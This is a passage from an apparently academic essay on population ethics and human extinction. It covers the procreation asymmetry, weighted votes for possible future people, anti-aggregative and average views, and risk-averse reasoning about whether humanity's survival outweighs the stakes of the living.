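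This view runs into trouble because our choice determines who those people are. In an example of Frick's, we must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. If we create J, J has a complaint and K, who doesn't exist, has none, so we should have created K. If we create K, the same reasoning implies that we should have created J. Either choice turns out to be wrong, although it is obvious that we should create J. Extinction raises a similar problem. Frick notes that on this view, once we have created someone happy, not creating them would have been wrong. So if humanity survives and flourishes, extinction would have wronged future people, but if humanity dies out, its extinction has wronged none of them.

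Roberts avoids this problem by accepting that people can lose by never existing, but holding that a loss matters morally only in an outcome where the person who suffers it exists. Noor's loss if humanity dies out therefore doesn't count, while a miserable person's loss from being created counts in full. J and K are no longer a problem, since each would exist to suffer the loss that creating them involves, and J's is smaller. This reproduces the asymmetry. But Roberts needs the claim that a person has zero welfare where she doesn't exist, and her rule may only restate the asymmetry rather than explain it. Someone who thinks that Noor loses 12 by never existing will want to know why her nonexistence is both the whole of her loss and the reason to ignore it.

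Another approach locates the asymmetry in what is good for people. Nebel, in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, explores the view that a miserable life is worse for a person than never existing, while a happy life is neither better nor worse for her than never existing, nor equally good. The explanation starts with conditional desires, such as my desire to scratch my nose if it itches. An itch I can't scratch is worse than no itch, but an itch I scratch is no better than never having had one. Nebel suggests that everything good for a person may work the same way, with her existence as the condition. A miserable life would then be like an itch she can't scratch, and never existing would be like having no itch.

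To motivate this, Nebel imagines that an asteroid may kill everyone tomorrow, including a twenty-year-old and a human being conceived today, who would both otherwise live happily to eighty. Many people think that death would be worse for the twenty-year-old, although she would lose twenty fewer years. But if both had only misery ahead of them, death would spare the newly conceived human more of it, and it seems better for him. If the loss of a happy future shrinks towards the start of a life, it is natural to suppose that it reaches zero when the life never starts. This won't persuade people who don't share the judgment about the two deaths, or who think that pleasure is simply good. Nebel claims only to show how the view could be true.

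In the best-known recent defence of the asymmetry, *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) argues that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, and that philosophers are wrong to treat well-being as something to promote, as if the aim were to have as much of it in the world as possible. Our reasons to keep promises are conditional in a similar way. I have a reason to keep any promise I make, and so a reason not to make one that I will have to break, but I have no reason to make promises just so that I can keep them. Likewise, I have a reason to see to it that if I create someone, her life goes well. If her life is bound to be miserable, I can comply only by not creating her, but if it would be happy, I comply whether or not I create her.

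Frick's account is also meant to explain why, if we are going to create someone, we should create the better-off person, which the appeal to complaints can't explain. *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* (Bykvist and Campbell 2025) criticises the account but considers it more plausible than earlier ones. Aaron (2022) argues that the analogies fail, and that even if we do good for people's sake, it doesn't follow that we have no reason to create them. *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (Aaron 2023) offers a different explanation. In *Against conditional beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a philosopher who teaches Frick's paper argues that it conflates two distinctions.

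The comparison with promises makes the asymmetry look less strange, because we accept the same pattern there. But promises may be a special case. An unmade promise is no loss because promises have little point apart from the arrangements they serve. The two sides disagree about whether the same is true of a happy life.

### Ninety-nine good lives and one bad one

So far we have considered happy and miserable lives separately, but humanity's survival would bring both. Suppose survival leads to 100 further lives, 99 worth +50 each and one worth −50, and extinction leads to none. Leaving aside everyone alive today, we can add up the future's value in three ways.

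| Which contingent lives count | The 99 good lives | The bad life | Weight for survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | +4,950 | −50 | +4,900 |
| None of them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only miserable ones | 0 | −50 | −50 |

Total utilitarianism gives the first result. The second follows from views like David Heyd's, on which only the people making the decision have moral standing. The third follows from a rule that Ben Bradley has stated but not endorsed, which scores an act by the happiness it gives to necessary people minus the misery it causes anyone. This rule is the most literal way to express the asymmetry as arithmetic, and under it the unborn count in favour of human extinction.

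This is the main difficulty for the asymmetry. If 99 million people were happy instead of 99, the result would still be −50, because each happy life counts for zero. And any long future will include some miserable lives, since, as Frick observes, if enough people have children, some of the children will almost certainly have lives that aren't worth living.

The interests of the living would outweigh this if the future population were small, but Thomas mentions the possibility of 10<sup>16</sup> future people, more than a million times the number now alive. Suppose that eight billion living people would each lose 25 units on average from extinction, or 200 billion in all. If one future person in a hundred is miserable at −50, their combined misery comes to 5,000,000 billion, 25,000 times as much. Even one miserable life in every two and a half million would match the whole loss of the living.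 Someone who applied the rule consistently would have to hope that everybody dies, painlessly if possible, even if the future would be wonderful for nearly everyone.

Ignoring the miserable too does not solve the problem. Heyd's view avoids the −50, but it implies that the misery of people not yet born is no reason against creating them, which is at least as hard to accept. If a group used AI to keep a trillion future people in torment, their suffering would not count in today's decision to allow this.

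### How defenders of the asymmetry avoid extinction

Critics sometimes argue that the asymmetry must be false because human survival is obviously better than extinction. Knutsson (2015), following the philosopher Christopher Meacham, replies that thought experiments about extinction bring in irrelevant considerations. People imagining the end of humanity may think of violent deaths, unfinished projects or ruined cities, none of which bears on whether adding happy lives is good. That is a fair warning about the 0 in the table, but it helps less with the −50. There the asymmetry itself seems to give a reason for extinction, and its defenders have to explain why that reason isn't decisive.

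Nebel attacks a principle that the argument for extinction relies on, that an outcome is worse overall if it is worse for someone and better for nobody. In Nebel's view, survival is worse for the one miserable person and better for none of the other 99, so the principle seems to imply that survival is worse overall. Nebel challenges the principle with a case involving three options in which different pairs of people exist.

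| Option | Dov | Ella | Femi |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | never exists |
| B | 20 | never exists | 10 |
| C | never exists | 10 | 20 |

If a happy life is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing, B is better than A for Dov and worse for nobody. Likewise, C is better than B for Femi and worse for nobody, and A is better than C for Ella and worse for nobody. If we should always reject an option when another is better for someone and worse for nobody, we must reject all three. So the principle is false, and we can't use it to show that the asymmetry commits us to extinction.

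This is a good argument against the principle, but it doesn't settle the original choice between survival and extinction, because two options can't form a circle of this kind. We still need to know how far, if at all, the 99 can offset the one, and Nebel admits to having no complete theory that would answer this.

Frick's partial answer is that good things in a life can cancel the moral force of the bad things in it, even though they give us no reason to create that life. He compares this to a tennis professional playing an amateur. The professional will certainly lose some points but win the match, so the lost points are no reason not to play. McMahan, in "Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist" (2009), had already called this idea "strikingly ad hoc". For people who already exist, happiness can both cancel misery and give us a reason to make them happy. He asked why happiness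 in a future life should cancel misery but give us no reason to create that life. Frick replies that this difference follows from his account of conditional reasons and needs no separate defence.

That may explain why an ordinary life with some pain in it is fine to create. But in our example the misery and the happiness belong to different people, and the happiness of the other 99 doesn't compensate the miserable one. Frick first replies that parents have serious reasons for having children that aren't moral reasons to add happy lives to the world, such as the hope of a richer and more meaningful life for themselves. These reasons can help to justify taking a small risk that a child will be miserable. But they belong to people already alive, and the wishes of parents can hardly justify trillions of miserable lives. Frick also argues that humanity should survive because it is valuable in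 itself, which doesn't depend on what the unborn have at stake.

A more direct solution lets some people's happy lives offset other people's miserable ones. Thomas borrows Joshua Gert's idea that some reasons can oblige us to act, while others can only make an act permissible. In Thomas's example, Adam can live alone at welfare level 10, or at the same level alongside Eve and Cain, who have good lives, and Abel, whose life is slightly bad at −1. Only Abel has a complaint, which by itself might oblige us not to create the three. But the good lives of Eve and Cain might justify creating them all, even though they can't require it. Pummer argues similarly in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* that suffering in a future life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, while happiness gives us only a permitting reason to create it.

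Thomas turns the idea into a rule. When one option contains extra people, we add up their welfare and count the total only if it is negative. The 100 lives in the example add up to +4,900, so they count for 0, and their welfare no longer gives us a reason to favour extinction. If the proportions were reversed, with 99 miserable lives and one happy one, they would count for −4,900 and we would have a strong reason not to bring that future about.

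This avoids the worst result, but McMahan's puzzle returns. Starting from the one miserable life, the first happy life raises the total from −50 to 0, and the other 98 make no difference. Why should happiness matter so much up to that point and then not at all? The miserable person might also object that other people's happiness doesn't compensate her. Still, almost everyone who has a child, or supports policies that help others have children, already accepts that a few bad lives don't make it wrong to create a whole generation. Thomas's rule fits that judgment better than the simple rule does.

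### Gambling on a good future

We don't know whether the future will be good. Suppose that survival has a 90% chance of leading to 100 people at +50, and a 10% chance that AI is used to oppress everyone and the 100 live at −50. If we applied Thomas's rule to each possibility separately, the good future would count for 0 and the bad one for −5,000. The expected value of survival would then be −500, so the unborn would favour extinction again. Any real decision carries some risk of a terrible future, so a solution that worked only under certainty would be of little use.

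Thomas avoids this by converting gambles into certainties before applying the rule, using three principles about which changes to a gamble make no moral difference. The first is that only each person's own chances under the two options matter. We can therefore rearrange the example so that the misery always strikes some ten of the hundred, rather than ever striking everyone at once, with each person keeping a 10% chance of it. The second is that it doesn't matter which people are affected, so we can let it be the same ten every time. The gamble is now a certainty of 90 good lives and ten bad ones. These add up to +4,000, and under the rule they count for 0. The third is that multiplying the population makes no difference if the pattern of interests stays the same. With all three principles, Thomas can extend any theory about certain outcomes to uncertain ones.

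Under an asymmetry of this kind, we count the expected total welfare of the extra people only if it is negative. In the example, the welfare of the unborn makes no difference to the case for survival until the chance of the bad future passes 50%. At 60%, the expected total is −1,000, which counts against survival.

A drawback of the method is that it treats a 10% risk that everyone is miserable the same as a certainty that a tenth of people are. Many would think universal misery especially bad, because nobody would be left to help. Thomas also notes that "ought to choose" may not be transitive if we accept the asymmetry, meaning that we may be required to choose x over y, and y over z, without being required to choose x over z. For choices among more than two options, he suggests borrowing methods that voting theorists developed for Condorcet's paradox. This matters for decisions about AI,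 which usually involve more than two options, since a company can also wait or train a smaller system.

### How much the unborn have at stake

If never existing is a loss, and the loss counts even though nobody is there to suffer it, each unborn person's stake is the value of their whole life. If there are 10<sup>16</sup> future people, in the same proportions as in the example, their stakes come to 490 million billion in favour of survival, about two and a half million times as much as the living would lose. The ratio stays the same even if a decision changes the risk of extinction by one chance in a million, because the expected stakes of the living and the unborn shrink by the same factor.

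On Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's account, each life is worth just as much to the person who lives it, but only if she lives. If Broome and Bykvist are right, the unborn have no personal stake in extinction, so the proportionality principle gives them no say in it. Their lives may still matter. Broome has argued that added lives can make the world better or worse, and a living person who agrees can take all 10<sup>16</sup> into account when she votes. But the stake and the vote are then hers, and if no one alive cares about the far future, no one has been denied a share of power.

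The asymmetry reduces the stake of happy contingent people to zero, but its versions differ on the miserable ones. Under the simple rule, each miserable person keeps a stake of 50 in favor of extinction. Under Thomas's version, the unborn as a group count for nothing as long as their future is good on balance. This result requires treating the unborn as a single group whose good and bad lives offset one another. If their individual stakes were added up instead, the happy would again contribute nothing, and the miserable would determine the total.

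The conclusion of the weaker version, on which happy lives count for something, is surprisingly sensitive to how much they count. In the example, the interests of the unborn favour extinction if a unit of future happiness counts for less than 1/99 as much as a unit of future misery, and survival if it counts for more. At 2%, each group of 100 lives counts for +49, and the whole future has about 24,500 times the weight of the living on the side of survival. Someone who is almost neutral about creating happy people may therefore reach almost the same practical conclusion as a total utilitarian, provided that the future is large enough.

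Defenders of the asymmetry also disagree about whether good future lives can justify making people who exist anyway worse off. On what Thomas calls a hard view they can't, and on a soft view they can, though they never require it. Suppose that a risky AI project would slightly improve the prospects of the living, because for them the chance of new medicines outweighs the chance of being killed. If the future would be good on balance, a hard view implies that we should go ahead, even though we might be the last generation. A soft view also permits us to hold back for the sake of the people who could come after us. When the future may be bad, however, both views can require sacrifices, and Thomas concludes that a great many theories would support efforts to reduce the number of bad future lives and make those that remain less bad.

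## The result of giving every possible future person a weighted vote

Gustaf Arrhenius's chapter in Bowman extends Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem, which covers only people who exist under both options, to an electorate in which a guardian angel votes on behalf of every person who might ever live. The result depends on whether never existing is a loss. If it is, the unborn have their whole lives at stake in a decision about extinction, and the vote ranks outcomes exactly as total utilitarianism does. If it isn't, the unborn have nothing at stake, and the living decide almost everything.

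Arrhenius means this, like the all-affected principle itself, as a standard for judging decisions, not as a plan for elections. He holds that decisions ought to be as democratic as possible, other things being equal, so liberty or equality can override democracy. The angels also fill a gap in the original theory. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggested at one point that the electorate as a whole could represent future people, but they didn't explain why voters with interests of their own would make good trustees. An angel avoids this problem because she has no interests except her client's.

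### Six assumptions and a sum

Arrhenius assumes the following:

1. Living people who can exercise a vote properly get one, with a weight proportional to their stake.
2. A guardian angel votes for each future person, and for each living person who can't exercise a vote properly, with a weight proportional to that person's stake.
3. A person's stake in a choice between A and B is |I(A) − I(B)|, where I(A) and I(B) are the levels of the person's interests under A and B. The bars mean that we ignore any minus sign.
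4. If a person exists under only one of the options, their stake is the level of their interests under that option.
5. People who vote for themselves vote for whichever option is better for them.
6. In each pair of options, the one with more weight behind it ranks higher.

Noor's life would be worth 12 if humanity survived, so her angel casts 12 votes for survival. If her life were worth −12 instead, the angel would cast 12 votes for extinction.

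We can find which option wins by adding up each person's contribution to A's lead over B. Someone who exists under both options adds I(A) − I(B), as in the original theorem. Someone who exists only under A adds I(A), since a good life brings votes for A and a miserable one brings votes for B. Someone who exists only under B subtracts I(B) for the same reason. The sum is the total welfare of everyone who would exist under A minus that of everyone who would exist under B, so A wins whenever it has the greater total.

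The result depends almost entirely on the fourth assumption, which in effect scores never existing as 0. Arrhenius has to assume this, because even if a good life is better for Noor than no life, it doesn't follow that it is better by 12. One could instead subtract a threshold of 8 from every contingent life, which would give her angel only 4 votes. The vote would then follow critical-level utilitarianism, on which an extra person improves the world only if their welfare is above a certain level. Zero is the more natural choice, because with a threshold of 8, an angel whose client would have a life worth 6 would have to vote against that life even though it is worth living and the angel is supposed to serve the client's interests.

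If never existing is neither better nor worse for anyone, the angels of contingent people have no reason to vote for either outcome, so they abstain or vote at random. A's lead then depends only on how much necessary people gain or lose. Arrhenius calls the resulting view Necessitarian Total Utilitarianism. Since a large decision soon changes who is born, he expects that "the present people will rule the world".

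This version also loses an advantage of weighted voting, because it can produce a cycle. In the example of Dov, Ella and Femi, each pair of options has only one person in common, and that person decides alone. Dov chooses B over A, Femi chooses C over B, and Ella chooses A over C. Letting necessary people decide can therefore settle a choice between two options without determining which of three is best.

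### Ten billion people against eleven billion

Tännsjö had considered a similar vote in 2007, using a choice between ten billion very happy people and eleven billion different people whose lives would be barely worth living. Consulting only representatives of the people who will exist doesn't help, since they won't object whichever choice is made. If every possible person has one vote, the eleven billion win, which seems wrong. Weighting the votes by stake reverses the result if, for example, the happy people are at welfare level 80 and the others at level 1.

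| Voting rule | For the happy population | For the larger population | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, 10 billion against 11 billion | 10 billion | 11 billion | Larger |
| Weighted votes, 10 billion against 11 billion | 800 billion | 11 billion | Happy |
| Weighted votes, 10 billion against 801 billion | 800 billion | 801 billion | Larger |

Even with the weights, the larger population wins once it exceeds 800 billion, although every life in it is barely worth living. This is Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better one consisting of many more people whose lives are barely worth living.

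Including the living makes it harder for the larger population to win, but doesn't prevent it. If the eight billion people alive today would also be at 80 in the happy future and at 1 in the other, each has a stake of 79, which adds 632 billion votes for the happy future. The larger population then needs more than 1,432 billion future people to win, instead of more than 800 billion.

Arrhenius notes that one can take this as a reductio of the whole scheme or as a new, partly democratic reason to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. That reason is weak, because anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion will also reject the fourth assumption or this way of adding up stakes, and nothing about democracy requires them to accept either. Tännsjö accepts the conclusion and thinks that giving less weight to lives barely worth living would bring in a special moral outlook that has no place in a method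 for adding up interests.

The scale also needs a meaningful zero. When the same people exist under both options, only the differences between their levels matter, so the zero can go anywhere. Here, zero has to be the level of a life just worth living. If we had set it one unit too high, the people at level 1 would really be at level 2, and their weight would double.

### The living as five per cent of the electorate

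Suppose the choice is between survival and extinction. Eight billion living people would each lose 40 years of life if humanity died out, and 80 billion future people would each live 70 years if it survived.

| | People | Life-years at stake for each | Total weight | Share if never existing is a loss | Share if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living | 8 billion | 40 | 320 billion | 5.4% | 100% |
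| Future | 80 billion | 70 | 5,600 billion | 94.6% | 0% |

In a straight vote between survival and extinction, these shares don't affect the result, because everybody votes for survival. They matter when the living want something that conflicts with survival. Suppose the living could each gain five healthy years from a course that made them the last generation. They would have 40 billion votes for it, and the angels would have 5,600 billion against. If the unborn had no stake, the vote for it would be unanimous.

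Possible future people would win the vote even if the future were not very long. The stakes of just 4.6 billion of them, far fewer than the number of people alive today, would outweigh everything the living have to lose.

### Crowding out the living

Many people will find this the opposite of democracy. According to Arrhenius, the philosopher Lars Bergström holds that democracy and the representation of future people fundamentally conflict, because the interests of the unborn can crowd out the influence of everyone alive.

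Minorities are often outvoted in a democracy, but they can hope to persuade some of their opponents or win the next vote. The living couldn't persuade an angel, who considers only her client's interests, and the unborn would still outnumber them at the next vote.

The objection is less serious for most policies than for extinction, because possible people don't all want the same thing. If two policies would each lead to 80 billion people living for 70 years, but to different people, the angels' votes cancel out and the living decide. The unborn vote as a bloc only when one option would give them many more lives, or much better ones. Extinction is the extreme case, because every angel of a happy person would vote against it.

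Crowding out is also troubling in private life. Brighouse and Fleurbaey apply proportionality to every decision, including a couple's decision about whether to have a child. The angel of a child who would live happily for 70 years has 70 votes, so the couple could rightfully say no only if they would lose more than that between them by having the child. This is absurd, but Arrhenius can avoid it because he allows some interests to trump others. A person's interest in controlling her own body surely trumps a possible child's interest in being born. A company that risks everyone's lives can't claim the same protection, so one can deny the angel a vote on whether a couple has a child and still want it to have a vote on what the company does.

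Influence can also take forms other than a vote. Arrhenius mentions vetoes, the right to make proposals and the right to take part in the discussion, and says that we still need a theory of which form suits which situation. If each angel had a veto, some angel would block every option, because almost any large decision prevents somebody's existence. A right to be heard would leave the living in charge, but the theorem would no longer apply, because it holds only if the angels have votes with the right weights.

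As a total utilitarian, Tännsjö has no objection in principle to the outcome of the vote. He objects that the representation is fanciful because it stretches the words "affect" and "represent" too far, and he adds that a vote in line with his own utilitarianism would have to include animals. He thinks that when we make decisions about the future, we should stop treating democracy as a way of adding up interests and treat it as a way of finding the morally right answer. This relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. For example, if each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three voters is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98%.

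The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time, and a larger electorate would be right even less often. Living voters who favour themselves over their successors may well be in this position. Tännsjö recognises that voters must aim for the right answer and do better than chance, but he defers the question of how to bring this about. His approach does have the advantage of leaving the moral question open, since voters looking for the right answer may decide against total utilitarianism, which is built into the angels' weights.

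### Claims that don't add up

All of this depends on adding one person's stake to another's. In *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, Moreno (2022) explores what follows if we refuse to do so. The refusal goes back to John Taurek, who imagined six people who need a drug to survive. Five of them need a fifth of the supply each, but the sixth, David, needs all of it. Taurek denied that the five dying would be worse than David dying. He asked for whom it would be worse, since no one stands to lose more than one life. Moreno follows Weyma Lübbe in preferring a lottery that gives David and the five an equal chance. On this view, when the stakes are unequal, we should look for the person with the strongest claim instead of the largest group.

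If the strongest claim decides the outcome, no number of people at level 1 can outweigh one person at level 80, so the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow. But this rule also implies that 10,000 fatal car accidents are no worse than one, which is hard to accept. Moreno admits that such cases are a challenge, but points out that under organ allocation rules in Europe and the United States, a patient who needs two organs isn't turned away in order to save two patients who need one each.

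Refusing to add up different people's claims doesn't necessarily favour the living. In the extinction example, each living person stands to lose 40 years and each future person 70, so future people have the strongest claims. And if survival is better for everyone, we can choose it without adding up claims.

Moreno argues that low probability weakens future people's claims. We can be fairly sure that giving out mosquito nets will save somebody from malaria, but a donation to AI safety research has only a small chance of making any difference to a given future person. If we multiply each person's claim by the chance that we help them, the malaria victim's is stronger. The large number of future people doesn't make us almost bound to help some of them, according to Moreno, because preventing extinction is like saving a sinking ship whose passengers live or die together. If 1,000 people are on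 the ship and we can give each of them an extra 0.1% chance of survival, the chance that we save anyone is still 0.1%. If they instead have a disease and a drug gives each of them the same extra chance independently, the chance that we save at least one is above 60%.

Curran, in *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), also finds that the claims of people in the far future are very weak, whether we judge them by their prospects beforehand or by how things turn out. According to a *Summary* of an earlier draft, Curran doesn't value future lives less than present ones, and the claims are weak only because we are uncertain whether we can help. Heikkinen, in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* (2022), argues that even some views that allow limited adding up of people's claims conflict with prioritizing the very long-run future.

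These are good arguments for mosquito nets, but they do less to show that the living have a stronger claim than the unborn to protection from extinction. A small chance of preventing a catastrophe shrinks the claims of both by the same factor. To put the living ahead, we also have to consider how unlikely any particular possible person is to be born. Even if humanity survives, one of countless other possible people will almost certainly be born instead of Noor. Each angel therefore has almost no claim when considered alone, but if we add up the angels' weighted votes, they equal the expected welfare of everyone who will be born.

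People sometimes agree to save the greater number because they don't know which group they will be in, and the policy gives each of them a better chance of being saved. Moreno points out that the living can't reach such an agreement with the unborn, because the living already know which group they belong to.

### Averages in a crowded world

Another way to resist the Repugnant Conclusion is to rank outcomes by average welfare instead of total welfare. A vote of guardian angels couldn't produce this ranking, because how much a person raises the average depends on everyone else's welfare as well as her own stake. But as a moral view, it seems to protect a small, happy population, since an average of 80 always ranks above an average of 1.

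Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that this protection disappears if there are enough others whose welfare the decision doesn't affect. Suppose ten trillion such beings exist at level 0. Adding ten billion people at 80 raises the average to about 0.080, but adding 900 billion people at 1 raises it to about 0.083, so the larger population ranks higher. In this example, it does so whenever there are more than about 7.1 trillion others. Tarsney and Thomas estimate very conservatively that 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Even if we count each animal as a small fraction of a human being because of its smaller brain and shorter life, the figure is above ten trillion.

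In general, as this background population grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with critical-level utilitarianism, with the background population's average welfare as the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas compare adding 10<sup>17</sup> future people (ten billion a century for a billion years) at welfare level 2 with raising ten billion present people from level 1 to 1.5. With no background population, adding the future people improves the average about twice as much as raising the present people's welfare does. With a background population of ten trillion at level 0, it improves the average about 4,000 times as much, and with 10<sup>20</sup>, about 40 million times as much.

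So switching from total to average welfare may do little to stop the future from outweighing the present. But if the universe is full of happy aliens whose average welfare is higher than our descendants' would be, an average utilitarian will count human survival as bad. Tarsney and Thomas argue against the simpler approach of ignoring everyone we can't affect, because it would mean giving up the aim of making the world as a whole better, and because average utilitarians living at different times could then work against one another even if they agreed on all the facts. Their figures measure how bad a catastrophe would be, but don't show how an average utilitarian should respond to the mere risk of one.

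### How cautious a guardian should be

An angel also must decide how to vote when her client's life might turn out well or badly. Suppose survival would give the client a 70% chance of a life worth 50 and a 30% chance of a life worth −50. The expected value is +20, which is a reason to vote for survival.

Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows more caution. We start with the worst result and add the possible improvement, multiplied by a function of its probability rather than by the probability itself. If the function is the square, 0.7 becomes 0.49 and the prospect is worth −50 + 0.49 × 100, or −1, so a cautious angel would vote for extinction.

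Buchak, in *Weighing the risks of climate change*, argues that we should give extra weight to the worse outcomes when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, as we do in climate policy. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, explains that this is because we shouldn't impose gambles on people that they might reasonably reject. Squaring the probabilities gives the worse result in an even gamble three times the weight of the better one, and Buchak considers up to about five times reasonable.

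Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, applies this kind of caution to human survival. In his model, a very long and happy future has a one in 100,000 chance, and an equally long future of misery has a one in ten million chance. Most of the remaining probability goes to a mediocre future. If we go by expected value, we should give money to reduce the risk of extinction. But squaring the probabilities doubles the weight of the miserable future and cuts the happy one's to one in ten billion. We would then do better to fund an imaginary charity working towards a painless end for humanity, even though the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. Pettigrew doesn't recommend this, and expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the moral assumptions that lead to it.

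Mogensen objects that Pettigrew applies caution to humanity's total welfare. If the aim is to respect people's attitudes to risk, Mogensen argues, we should apply caution to each person's own prospects instead. These approaches can lead to different choices. Suppose a lottery can be arranged in two ways. In the first, Afryea gets a million dollars for certain and Beom-seok has a 10% chance of five million. In the second, Afryea has an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, while Beom-seok has an 11% chance of one million. Many cautious people would prefer the first arrangement in either position. But Mogensen sets up the lottery so that, whichever ticket wins, both arrangements give out the same prizes, though sometimes to different people. The total is therefore the same under both, so caution about the total gives us no reason to choose the first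 arrangement, even if both people prefer it.

In *Utilitarianism and risk*, his 2023 reply to Mogensen, Pettigrew points out that utilitarians face a similar problem even without special attitudes to risk, because people can rationally disagree about probabilities. For example, suppose Asa and Bea can choose between 2 each for certain and a gamble that pays Asa 3 if share prices rise and Bea 3 if they don't. If each is 90% sure of winning, both prefer the gamble, although they are certain to get less in total. This is a fair point about utilitarianism, but it doesn't explain why someone who wants to respect people's attitudes to risk should overrule Asa and Bea.

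Applying caution to each person separately is also difficult when some of them may never exist. Any real decision about AI leaves some chance of extinction, so an angel would have to combine her client's possible lives with the possibility of no life at all. Mogensen, like Bykvist, denies that people have any level of welfare in outcomes where they don't exist. That view rules out both this combination and the zero in Arrhenius's fourth assumption. If we consider only people who are certain to exist, respect for their attitudes to risk has almost no bearing on the distant future. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that we need to take other people's attitudes to risk into account, and argue that a version of the non-identity problem undermines the case for considering those of future people. They conclude that we shouldn't work to hasten human extinction.

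## Reasons against extinction that do not rest on the stakes of the unborn

If Broome and Bykvist are right that people lose nothing by never being born, then if an AI system killed everyone in 2040, the only losers would be the people alive at the time. Many people would still think extinction worse than the sum of those deaths. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will also die if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The key difference seems to be that others will outlive them, and philosophers disagree about why this matters.

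### Peace, a war that kills 99% and a war that kills everyone

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, but Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was very much bigger than the step from peace to 99%. He expected most people to consider the first step bigger, and researchers have since tested that guess in surveys.

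Parfit claims that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. If we count only the stakes of the living, he is wrong. In a world of eight billion people, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one kills another 80 million, so the difference between peace and the smaller war is 99 times as large. Parfit was thinking of what would come afterwards. The survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, the Earth will be habitable for at least a billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old.

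He thought two groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. One of them, Henry Sidgwick, called the end of humanity "the greatest of conceivable crimes" (quoted in Beard and Kaczmarek 2019, *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*). The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and the highest achievements in these areas probably lie ahead. On both views, extinction is worse than the smaller war even though it is not worse for the people who never exist.

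The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the first view into a practical priority with his rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. This includes extinction and any future in which a small population survives in misery. Later writers call the broader position longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is one of the main moral priorities of our time, or the main one. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, report Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's estimate that we should expect 10<sup>14</sup> future people even if humanity never leaves Earth. Reducing the risk of extinction by one chance in a million would then, in expectation, save 8,000 living people and add 100 million future lives.

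These figures depend on how dangerous later centuries will be. If the risk of extinction is 10% in every century, humanity can expect to survive nine more. Eliminating this century's risk would raise that to ten, a gain of one century. But if the risk falls to one in a million per century after this one, the gain is 100,000 centuries. With ten billion people in each century, the future lives gained would outnumber the living people saved by about twelve to one in the first case and by more than a million to one in the second. Schmidt and Barrett call it controversial to assume that the risk will fall so far, and think that longtermists who look millions of years ahead arguably need this assumption.

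People who accept the procreation asymmetry and see no value in adding happy lives have a more basic objection. In an abstract that Queen's University published, the philosopher Owen Clifton adds that the utilitarian view has trouble explaining why losing a utopia would be terrible but losing a dystopia would not, since a large enough dystopia could contain more happiness. Longtermists sometimes answer such doubts by appealing to moral uncertainty. Someone who thought there was only a 1% chance that added lives matter would still count 10<sup>14</sup> of them as 10<sup>12</sup>, or 125 times the number of people now alive. But the same reasoning could make any theory prevail if the numbers it posited were large enough.

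Even if the impersonal view is true, the 100 million extra lives don't increase anyone's stake, so a voter who cares about them gets the same weight as one who doesn't.

### The value of humanity itself

Johann Frick, who defends the procreation asymmetry, still thinks we should ensure that humanity survives. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art or a natural wonder may be. He points to our capacity for language and rational thought, our sensitivity to moral reasons, our art and science, and our sense of history. The right response to something with final value is often to cherish and protect it, which doesn't require making more of it.

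On the total view, only the number of happy lives matters, so it makes no difference whether trillions of people live at once, followed by extinction, or the same number live over many thousands of years. Frick can explain the judgment that the longer history is better. He also imagines a world in which each generation vanishes without trace before the next is born. The species survives, but much of what seems valuable about humanity is gone, because there are no traditions and no parents who know their children.

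The political theorist Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, objects to Frick that, because people die, preserving humanity is different from preserving an object. We can protect the Great Sphinx of Giza without building another, but humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if somebody plants new trees. If Frick means that individual humans have final value, respecting that value doesn't require us to create more of them, and humanity may die out. If he means that humanity as a whole has final value, we do have a reason to create people after all. I think Frick can accept the second option without giving up much. We would have reason to create some people for humanity's sake, though not for their own, just as a forester plants a tree for the sake of the forest.

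Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, asks how great this extra value is. Imagine a future of 1,000 people whose lives are each worth either +1 or −1. With 500 of each, their welfare cancels out, and any value that humanity has in itself makes survival better than extinction. If one good life becomes a bad one, total welfare falls to −2. If survival is now worse than extinction, humanity's own value is tiny. If survival is still better, it must stop being better at some larger number of bad lives. Setting humanity's value at 100 would put that point at 550 bad lives, but the choice of 100 seems arbitrary. Fanciullo considers the reply that such outcomes may be only roughly comparable, as Einstein's genius and Bach's are, but thinks this only moves the arbitrary point.

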